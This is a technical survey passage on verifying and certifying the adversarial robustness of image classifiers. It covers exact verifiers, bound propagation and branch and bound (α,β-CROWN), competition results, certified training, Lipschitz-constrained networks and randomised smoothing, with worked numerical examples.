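The same experiment tested whether adversarial training had moved adversarial examples further away or only made them harder to find. Under L∞, verification finished on both networks for 35 image-target pairs. The mean true minimum distance was 0.039 on the plain network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one, about 4.2 times as far. (The paper reports this as a 423% improvement, but that is the ratio, and the increase is 323%.) The attack came within about 12% of the minimum on both networks, so there was no sign that training had only made the network resistant to this attack.

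This result holds against any future attack because the verifier proved, for each pair, that no image within the lower bound is classified as the target class.

The proof covers only these 35 pairs and these two networks. The verifier checks one target digit at a time, so it must rule out all nine wrong digits before an image counts as robust at a given distance. On seven of the 35 pairs, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

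The factor of 4.2 may also be somewhat high, because the runs that finished on the plain network were those with small distances. Over all 90 runs, using the best distance found before time ran out, the means were 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. Some of those distances are only upper bounds, so they don't settle the question either.

Reluplex finished more than twice as many L∞ runs on the adversarially trained network, and Carlini and colleagues couldn't explain why. They checked whether fewer units switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference. Tjeng and colleagues later found that solving time depends on a different count, the number of units the verifier cannot prove to be always on or always off.

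### What PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues verified whole test sets instead of a few images. For some MNIST networks, they determined whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, so certified accuracy equalled robust accuracy and they could measure PGD's error directly. The first four networks below have the same layout, and each was trained for the budget shown.

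| Network | Budget (L∞) | Accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 points |

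PGD was most likely to fail on images whose minimum adversarial distance was only just within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the region from which the search reaches an adversarial example. In the one-input network, that region runs from 0.5 to 1 at ε = 1, a quarter of the allowed range, and from 0.5 to 2 at ε = 2, three eighths of the range. An adversarial example is therefore easier to find with the larger budget.

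They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget. The network would then look robust under PGD even though it isn't.

### Seven attacks on eighteen networks

Marro and Lombardi compared attacks with exact distances on a larger scale and published the results as a dataset called UG100. They trained eighteen networks, nine for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, using either ordinary training or one of two forms of adversarial training. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 weights. For roughly 2,250 images from each dataset, they ran seven attacks, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example. They then used the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues to find the true minimum L∞ distance.

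The smallest distance the attacks found was on average 4.09% above the true minimum on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the difference was less than one brightness step for 98% of images. A faster version of the attacks did about as well and took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main experiment used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

These gaps are smaller than the 12% for the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, but the two studies differ in more than the number of attacks. UG100 looks for the nearest image classified as any wrong class, rather than as a chosen target class.

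The error was also predictable, because a straight line relating the attacks' distance to the true one explained more than 99% of the variation. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct an attack's overestimate, which would often be enough to judge whether an input is robust when a proof would take too much computation. But the correction's accuracy depends on the networks used to calibrate it. A defence that masks gradients could make the attack greatly overestimate the distance or find no adversarial example.

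The analysis leaves out the cases where the verifier did not find the exact minimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. For the most accurate CIFAR-10 network, the share was 44%. If images that are hard to verify are also hard to attack well, the true average gap is larger than reported.

### From small networks to large ones

The networks in these studies were easy to verify partly because the researchers chose them that way. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for designs that were reasonably accurate and that the verifier could handle. Even so, their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly.

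Carlini and colleagues argue that small networks are still informative about defences meant for large ones. In their view, a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure. The detector based on principal components is one exception. It relied on the black borders of MNIST images, so a proof that it worked on MNIST would have been little evidence that it worked elsewhere.

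Negative results carry over better, because if a defence provably leaves adversarial examples just as close on a small network, we need a reason to expect it to work on a large one. A small copy of a defended network can also reveal gradient masking. If an attack finds examples within 12% of the true minimum distance on the plain network, but only at five times the minimum on the defended one, the defence is causing the attack to miss closer examples.

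Whether an exact verifier can handle a network depends on more than the network's size. Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU units at ε = 8/255 and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The network's training had left an average of 1,906 units undecided between active and inactive. The same network misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered test images.

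## Fast bounds: relaxation, bound propagation and branching

When many units in a network could be either on or off within the allowed region, a mixed-integer solver often runs out of time. Faster verifiers first compute a lower bound on the margin that provably holds throughout that region. If the bound is positive, the network is robust at that input. If it is negative, the network may still be robust, so the verifier either returns "unknown" or divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each of them.

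### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer from the input to the output. Suppose a unit computes w·x + b and each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Its smallest possible value uses lᵢ wherever the weight is positive and uᵢ wherever it is negative:

lower limit = b + Σ max(wᵢ, 0)·lᵢ + Σ min(wᵢ, 0)·uᵢ

The formula for the upper limit is the same, with lᵢ and uᵢ swapped. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

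Take the one-input network at ε = 0.8, so that x lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The true worst margin is 2.75 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.35, so the network is robust. The intervals are:

| Unit | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First, ReLU(x − 0.25) | −1.05 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.55 |
| Second, ReLU(x − 0.5) | −1.3 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

The margin is 1 plus the first output minus four times the second, so the lower bound is 1 + 0 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, and the answer is "unknown".

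The bound is too low because it combines two outputs that cannot occur together. The first unit outputs 0 only if x is at most 0.25, and the second outputs 0.3 only if x is 0.8. Interval bounds treat the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x. On this network they certify robustness only up to ε = 0.75, although the minimum adversarial distance is about 0.917. In deep networks the error usually grows with every layer. Maleki and Adibi describe interval bounds as crude but very fast, and often used in training.

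### Straight lines around a ReLU

CROWN, a method from 2018, preserves the link to the input by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below the graph. A unit that is always on or always off is already linear, so it needs no approximation.

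CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unit's output with the lower line if the output has a positive coefficient and with the upper line if the coefficient is negative, so the expression can only get smaller. At the end, a single linear function a·x + c remains. Its minimum within an L∞ budget around the clean input x₀ is

a·x₀ + c − ε·Σ|aᵢ|

This is the same calculation that makes FGSM exact on a linear model, used here to prove robustness instead of to attack.

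In the one-input network, the second unit has the coefficient −4, so it gets its upper line, 0.3 × (x − 0.5 + 1.3)/1.6 = 0.1875(x + 0.8). The first unit has the coefficient 1 and gets its lower line, α(x − 0.25). Together they give

m(x) ≥ 1 + α(x − 0.25) − 0.75(x + 0.8) = 0.4 − 0.25α + (α − 0.75)x

The result depends on the slope α:

| α | Linear bound on the margin | Lowest value for x from −0.8 to 0.8 |
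|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 − 0.75x | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.15 + 0.25x | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

CROWN usually sets the slope to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, because this leaves less area between the two lines. For the first unit, u is 0.55 and −l is 1.05, so the slope is 0. The bound is then −0.2, no better than with intervals.

### Optimised slopes

With a slope of 0.75, the lower bound proves that the network is robust at ε = 0.8. α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent on the lower bound. Here it moves α to 0.75, where the two terms in x cancel. With the best slope for each ε, linear bounds certify this network up to about ε = 0.89.

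Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN's search can stop at any time. If the search gets stuck, the bound is still valid but looser than necessary.

In a network with several layers, the verifier also needs limits l and u for each hidden unit, which it gets by running the same backward calculation from that unit. Tighter limits bring the two lines closer together, so the verifier α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes used for the hidden limits along with those used for the final margin. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

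### The convex relaxation barrier

At ε = 0.9 the one-input network is still robust, with a worst-case margin of 0.05. But the best slope gives a lower bound of −0.022, so α-CROWN returns "unknown".

A better choice of lines would not help. The lines y = 0 and y = z below the ReLU and the sloping line above it form a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A method that encloses each unit separately in a convex region therefore cannot prove a bound higher than the lowest margin over all the triangles together. Finding that minimum is a linear program, and for this network at ε = 0.9 the answer is also −0.022. The minimum occurs at x = 0.25, where the solution gives the second unit an output of 0.256. The triangle allows this value even though the real unit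 outputs 0 there.

Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. In their MNIST experiments, solving the linear programs exactly still left a wide gap between the certified distances and the distances at which PGD succeeds, so faster computers or better slopes cannot close it.

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each unit separately. One way past it is to add constraints that link several units. α,β-CROWN does this with cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations. Semidefinite relaxations also link units. According to Maleki and Adibi, these relaxations generally give the strongest certificates of any convex relaxation but take far more computation. The other way past the barrier is to split the problem into cases.

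### Branch and bound

Branch and bound computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem. If the bound is negative, the method splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It sets aside the parts with positive bounds and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved every part or found an input with a negative margin.

The simplest way to split is to divide the range of an input. At ε = 0.8, dividing the one-input problem at x = 0.5 is enough for plain intervals to prove robustness:

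| Range of x | First unit's output | Second unit's output | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.3 | 1 + 0.25 − 1.2 = 0.05 |

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains how α,β-CROWN does the same with linear bounds. The verifier uses each piece's linear bound to choose which input to divide next and processes many pieces in parallel. Once the pieces are small, the linear bounds are often tight enough for a proof.

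Splitting input ranges works well when the network has few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

For images, verifiers usually split on the state of a ReLU unit instead, as Reluplex does. At ε = 0.9, where no relaxation of separate units succeeds, one split on the second unit is enough, though the verifier must then solve two problems. If the unit is off, the margin is at least 1. If it is on, its output is exactly x − 0.5. With a lower bound of slope 1 on the first unit, the margin is then at least 2.75 − 3x, which is at least 0.05.

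Each split also restricts the input. If the first unit is on, for example, x must be at least 0.25. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, notes that bound propagation methods generally cannot use such a restriction, and that β-CROWN can. At ε = 0.8, with the first unit on, the linear bound is 0.15 + 0.25x. Ordinary bound propagation minimises this over the whole range and gets −0.05 at x = −0.8, an input that does not belong to this case. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of the restriction:

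m(x) ≥ 0.15 + 0.25x − β(x − 0.25), for any β ≥ 0

Within this case x − 0.25 is never negative, so subtracting β(x − 0.25) from the right-hand side cannot raise it, and the bound stays valid. With β = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.2125. β-CROWN finds β by gradient ascent, just as α-CROWN finds the slopes.

If the verifier splits on the first unit without recomputing the limits on the second, the best bound stays at 0.2125 in both cases. Splitting on the second unit gives bounds of 1 and 0.35, and 0.35 is the true worst margin. After an unhelpful split, the verifier has to do almost the same work twice.

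Once branching has fixed every undecided unit as on or off, each remaining case is linear, and optimal values of β make its bound exact. Branch and bound is therefore complete, but its running time, like that of other complete verifiers, can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units.

### Choosing splits by looking ahead

α,β-CROWN normally chooses its splits with filtered smart branching. This rule makes a shortlist of promising units, tries one split on each and keeps the unit whose split improves the bounds most. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, tested whether a longer trial pays off. Their method tries two successive splits for each unit on the shortlist. It does this only near the start of the search, where a poor choice affects everything that follows, and then returns to the usual rule.

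They added the method to two verifiers. The first was Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that runs on ordinary processors. For Marabou, they scored a trial split by the number of other units it settles. If it settles a units in one case and b in the other, the score is

a·b/(a + b + 1)

This favours balanced splits. A split that settles nine units in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores about 2.3.

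Lookahead produced its largest gain on NAP, a set of 235 problems about broad patterns of unit activity, where Marabou solved 47 instead of 30. This is the "57% more" in the paper's abstract. The gain depends on the settings, and four of the nine versions that Davis and colleagues tried solved only 36. Across six sets of problems and two basic branching rules, lookahead increased the number of solved problems in eight of twelve comparisons, made no difference in two and reduced it slightly in two.

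The extra trials increased Marabou's running time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds on one easy problem, but cut it from 538 to 66 seconds on one hard problem.

Better branching mainly made α,β-CROWN faster. On problems that needed branching, the average speedup was between 15% and 24%, depending on the network. Across six image networks, the number of problems solved rose from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. A 20% speedup lets the verifier solve few additional problems because the number of cases can double with every additional split.

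Marabou can also use trial splits to settle units permanently, since a unit that is on in both cases of a split must be on throughout. Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN, calling it unsound there because tighter limits on one unit can make CROWN's slope rule produce looser bounds elsewhere. But a looser bound is still true, so their reason seems to explain a loss of precision rather than soundness.

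### The verification competition

Developers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of problems, and each problem has a network, a property to check and a time limit. The time limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it.

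A verifier earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or refutes it. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and none for running out of time. A verifier that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run that input through the network. They don't require a checkable proof when a verifier reports that the property holds. If verifiers disagree, a valid counterexample decides the result.

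The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100. With 16 regular benchmarks, the highest possible total is 1,600.

| Verifier | Score in 2025 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 6 | 11 |
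| SobolBox | 593.3 | 7 | 12 |

α,β-CROWN lost 32.1 of its missing 33.1 points on one benchmark, CIFAR-100, which uses small pictures in 100 classes. NNV came first there with 190 claimed proofs on 200 problems. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of the problems had both a claimed proof and a counterexample. In a second count, which allowed for tiny rounding differences, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600.

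Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers are converging on the same design, linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. Verification has also become much faster. In 2017 Reluplex needed days for some ACAS Xu properties and never finished others. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

The next competition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 verifiers, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a newcomer that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Another newcomer, SuperSimple, runs only a PGD attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. Its developer entered it as a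 baseline, to show how much simple methods can solve. It came ninth, although some of the four verifiers below it entered only part of the benchmarks.

The winner of a verification competition may fail on problems that other verifiers solve. König ran eight complete verifiers, chosen largely from the leaders of the 2021 and 2022 competitions, on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Of 2,500 problems on MNIST networks with ReLU units, 2,308 were solved by at least one of the three GPU verifiers, but only 948 were solved by all three. König used the default settings, as an ordinary user might, whereas competitors can tune their verifiers to each benchmark.

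### What size of network can be verified now

These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2025 benchmarks:

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Fully connected image networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
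| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

When every pixel may change, image classifiers can be routinely verified up to roughly a few million weights. With 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the problems on the CIFAR-100 networks and 87.5% on the TinyImageNet network. Both benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already certify, so these percentages are not certified accuracies, and the remaining images are harder than average. However, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, which makes a network easier to verify.

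Davis and colleagues report 14.4 to 31.6 million weights for the CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks in their experiments, but some of these appear to be the same networks that the competition lists at 2.5 to 3.8 million. Even if the larger counts are right, α,β-CROWN with lookahead left 88 of 200 CIFAR-100 problems unsolved after six minutes each.

VGG-16 has 138 million weights, but the result for it comes from a benchmark of only 18 problems. They range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 colour values. A change to one pixel usually leaves far fewer units undecided than a change of the same size to the whole image. The result shows that a network of this size can be verified for some images and some changes, which is a much weaker result than certifying its accuracy on a test set.

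A network with many weights can also be easier to verify than one with few. Three verifiers solved all 21 problems on a set of image-generating networks with up to 68 million weights, because these networks have only five inputs to vary. Vision transformers with about 70,000 weights were much harder. Transformers contain operations such as softmax and products of two varying quantities, which need their own relaxations. The benchmark's designers kept the networks shallow and narrow and allowed changes of only 1/255 per colour value, but α,β-CROWN still left 75 problems (37.5%) undecided. The benchmark includes only images on which PGD found no adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, so neither method settled whether the networks were robust on those 75 problems.

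## Networks built to be certified

Networks trained only against attacks are usually very hard to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used PGD attacks to train a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. A branch-and-bound verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For a network with the same architecture that was trained to be verifiable, 64.4% of those images were certified.

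Designers can make networks certifiable by including a verifier's bounds in the training loss, by building the network from layers that limit how fast its output can change, or by adding random noise to copies of the input and certifying the majority vote of the network's predictions on them.

### Training on interval bounds

Certified training replaces the loss an attack achieves with a loss computed from a verifier's bound. The simplest version uses interval bounds to compute a lower bound on the margin against each wrong class, then computes cross-entropy from those lower bounds. This loss is never below the true worst-case loss.

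For the one-input network at ε = 0.8, the interval bound on the margin is −0.2, although the true worst margin is 0.35. The interval loss is therefore log(1 + exp(0.2)) = 0.80, while the true worst-case loss is 0.53. Training lowers the interval loss by changing the weights. If it reduces the weight on the second unit from 4 to 3, the bound rises to 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1, which certifies the network.

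But the new margin stays positive until x = 1.125, so the network now puts x = 1 in the same class as x = 0, while the original network put them in different classes. If the original classification of x = 1 was correct, training has introduced an error to make robustness provable, even though the original network was already robust at this budget.

Training keeps the interval error small in a deep network by restricting the weights. Melis and colleagues describe the early methods as over-regularised. In the results they compile, a CIFAR-10 network trained on interval bounds at ε = 2/255 classified 67.49% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.67% for their adversarially trained network.

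Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds such as CROWN's usually produces worse networks than training with looser interval bounds. One explanation is that the tighter bounds can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. For example, CROWN's usual slope rule switches from 0 to 1 as soon as u exceeds −l, and the bound can jump as a result. Interval bounds change continuously, which suits gradient descent.

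### Mixing attack losses with bound losses

An attack's loss can be too low and the interval loss is usually too high, so later methods aim between the two. MTL-IBP does this directly, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

(1 − λ) · attack loss + λ · interval loss

In the one-input network, PGD started from the clean input gives a loss of 0.31, so λ = 0.45 would reproduce the true worst-case loss of 0.53. Nobody knows the true worst-case loss of a real network, so trainers choose λ by experiment.

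SABR first runs an attack, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the adversarial example it finds, because a smaller box reduces the error in the bounds. TAPS splits the network in two and trains the first part with interval bounds and the second with attacks.

These mixed losses can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

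### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 add an adversarially trained teacher, which is accurate but hard to certify. In CC-Dist, De Palma trains a student with the same architecture to match the teacher's last hidden layer, even when the student's input has been attacked. CC-Dist applies the same mixture of attacks and interval bounds to the matching loss as to the classification loss.

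Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but certified accuracy did not change significantly.

AD-CERT, a method by Melis and colleagues, trains the student on adversarial examples to output the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean images. A separate interval loss makes the student verifiable. As in defensive distillation, the student learns from soft labels, but the temperature is always 1.

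Soft labels also give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", the loss is lowest when the student's logits for the two digits differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that soft labels therefore make the training objective smoother.

The soft labels alone do not make the student robust. In a test without the interval loss, the teacher kept 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. A student that learned to match the teacher's probabilities on clean images kept 0.52%, while one that learned from adversarial examples kept 41.64%.

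These are the published results for networks with ReLU units, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
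| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

At ε = 8/255, the four later methods raised clean accuracy by 4 to 7 points over interval bounds alone, but none raised certified accuracy by more than about half a point.

Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT certifies up to 5.4 points more than CC-Dist in a controlled comparison. They ran both methods with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist certified only 59.80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 64.60% in De Palma's own tests. AD-CERT's lead over that higher figure is about half a point. The most important settings shared by the two methods matched De Palma's, so Melis and colleagues name the teacher network as the main remaining difference between the two CC-Dist results. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and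 its teacher might narrow the gap.

The weight on the interval loss can be very small. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped sharply.

Their CIFAR-10 student at ε = 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 36.69%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The teacher had an accuracy of 41.99% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy almost 20 points higher than the student's. It may well be the more robust network, but the verifier could certify almost none of its answers. Melis and colleagues put every teacher's certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier failed on the first ten images, which is a very small sample. De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher had a certified accuracy of 17.4%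 on 500 images, and at that rate the verifier would fail on ten images in a row about 15% of the time.

### Networks with a limited slope

The first certificate for the one-input network worked because the network's margin never falls faster than 3 per unit of x. Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, so that a single run of the network is enough for a certificate.

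Suppose that changing the input by δ never changes the vector of logits by more than L·‖δ‖, with both changes measured in L2. The correct class loses its lead over another class only if its logit falls, the other rises, or both. For a logit change of a given size, the lead shrinks most when the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions. It then shrinks by √2 times the size of the change. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and the answer cannot change as long as

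‖δ‖ < m(x) / (√2·L)

If L = 1 and the two highest logits are 2.10 and 1.76, the margin is 0.34 and the certified radius is 0.34/1.414 = 0.24. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image with this radius. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the same image, about 30 times as large, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the slope is known.

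Every network made of linear layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant. The easy way to estimate it is to multiply together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, but the result is far too large. In the one-input network, the first layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most √2 and the last by at most √17, for a product of 5.8. The resulting certificate is 0.17, half of what the true steepest slope gives.

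Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can stretch a change at all, so that L is at most 1. They do this in three main ways:

- **A penalty in the loss** pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all distances. It usually gets close but does not guarantee the limit.
- **A formula for the weights** turns freely chosen numbers into a matrix that always respects the limit. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ). For a two-by-two matrix θ it always gives a rotation, and rotating two points never moves them further apart.
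- **A restricted optimiser** starts with orthogonal matrices and only takes steps that keep them orthogonal. LipNeXt, a 2026 design that its developers scaled to billions of weights, works this way.

A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins, which make its certificates correct but useless. The training loss therefore has to reward margins of at least √2·ε. GloRo, for example, adds a class whose logit is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε, and an input is certified exactly when the added class does not win. The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues reduces the reward for images whose margins are already large, so training concentrates on the others.

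More training data improves certified accuracy, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Training on additional images generated by diffusion models has added up to 8 points.

Transformers remain hard to certify because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and the slope of such a product can grow without limit. For example, the slope of x·x is 2x, which keeps growing as x does. Researchers have built substitutes for attention whose slope is limited, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

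The same argument works for L∞ with 2 in place of √2, provided the layers satisfy the limit in that norm. SortNet, an L∞ design, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, more than any method in the table above. De Palma suspects ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at budgets this large.

### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier of any size because it never examines the layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a base network f and define a new, smoothed classifier g:

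g(x) = the class that f is most likely to give for x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If f gives one class with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g returns that class for every input within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16.

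The proof looks for the worst base network that still has this p. For a given change δ, that network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, with the right class on the near side and the wrong class beyond. Moving the input by δ brings it closer to the boundary, and the probability of the right class falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, the worst network's share of votes for the original class falls from 0.99 to 0.91 after a change of size 0.5 and to 0.63 after a change of size 1. At size 1.16 it reaches 1/2 and the vote is tied. Since this network is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

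The one-input network has exactly this form, because it classifies inputs correctly below 11/12 and incorrectly above it. With σ = 0.5, it classifies noisy copies of x = 0 correctly 96.7% of the time, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1.833 = 0.917, the true minimum adversarial distance. Neither interval bounds nor α-CROWN could certify this distance without splitting.

For an image classifier, p can only be estimated. Cohen and colleagues do this by sampling:

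1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it gives that class.
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit for p that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this limit is above 1/2, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the first 100 helped to choose the class and would bias the estimate.

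Sampling also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ, even if the true radius is infinite. (Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ, which would need about 218,000 copies.)

The guarantee is probabilistic. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an average of up to ten in every 10,000 could be wrong.

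The guarantee also covers only g, not the base network f. Suppose f takes a single number x and is right everywhere except between x = 0.10 and x = 0.11. With σ = 0.5, noise added to x = 0 lands in that gap less than 1% of the time, so g has a certified radius of about 1.2 at x = 0. But f has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1, so anyone who certifies g and then deploys f has no guarantee.

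The smoothed classifier g runs the base network f on many noisy copies of an image to produce each answer. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, and g abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make g abstain by moving an image close to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote among the copies is nearly tied.

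The base network has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

### Cleaning the image first

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so smoothing it directly gives poor certificates. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base network f, so the proof still applies.

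Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a public diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they are already denoisers. Their training mixes each image with noise in the proportions √a and √(1 − a), where a depends on the step. To match a smoothing level σ, the program picks the step where (1 − a)/a = σ², so σ = 0.5 gives a = 0.8. It then adds the noise, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs further training.

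These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet that Carlini and colleagues compiled in 2022:

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | *Denoised Smoothing* | Best earlier method | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 33% | 57% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 14% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
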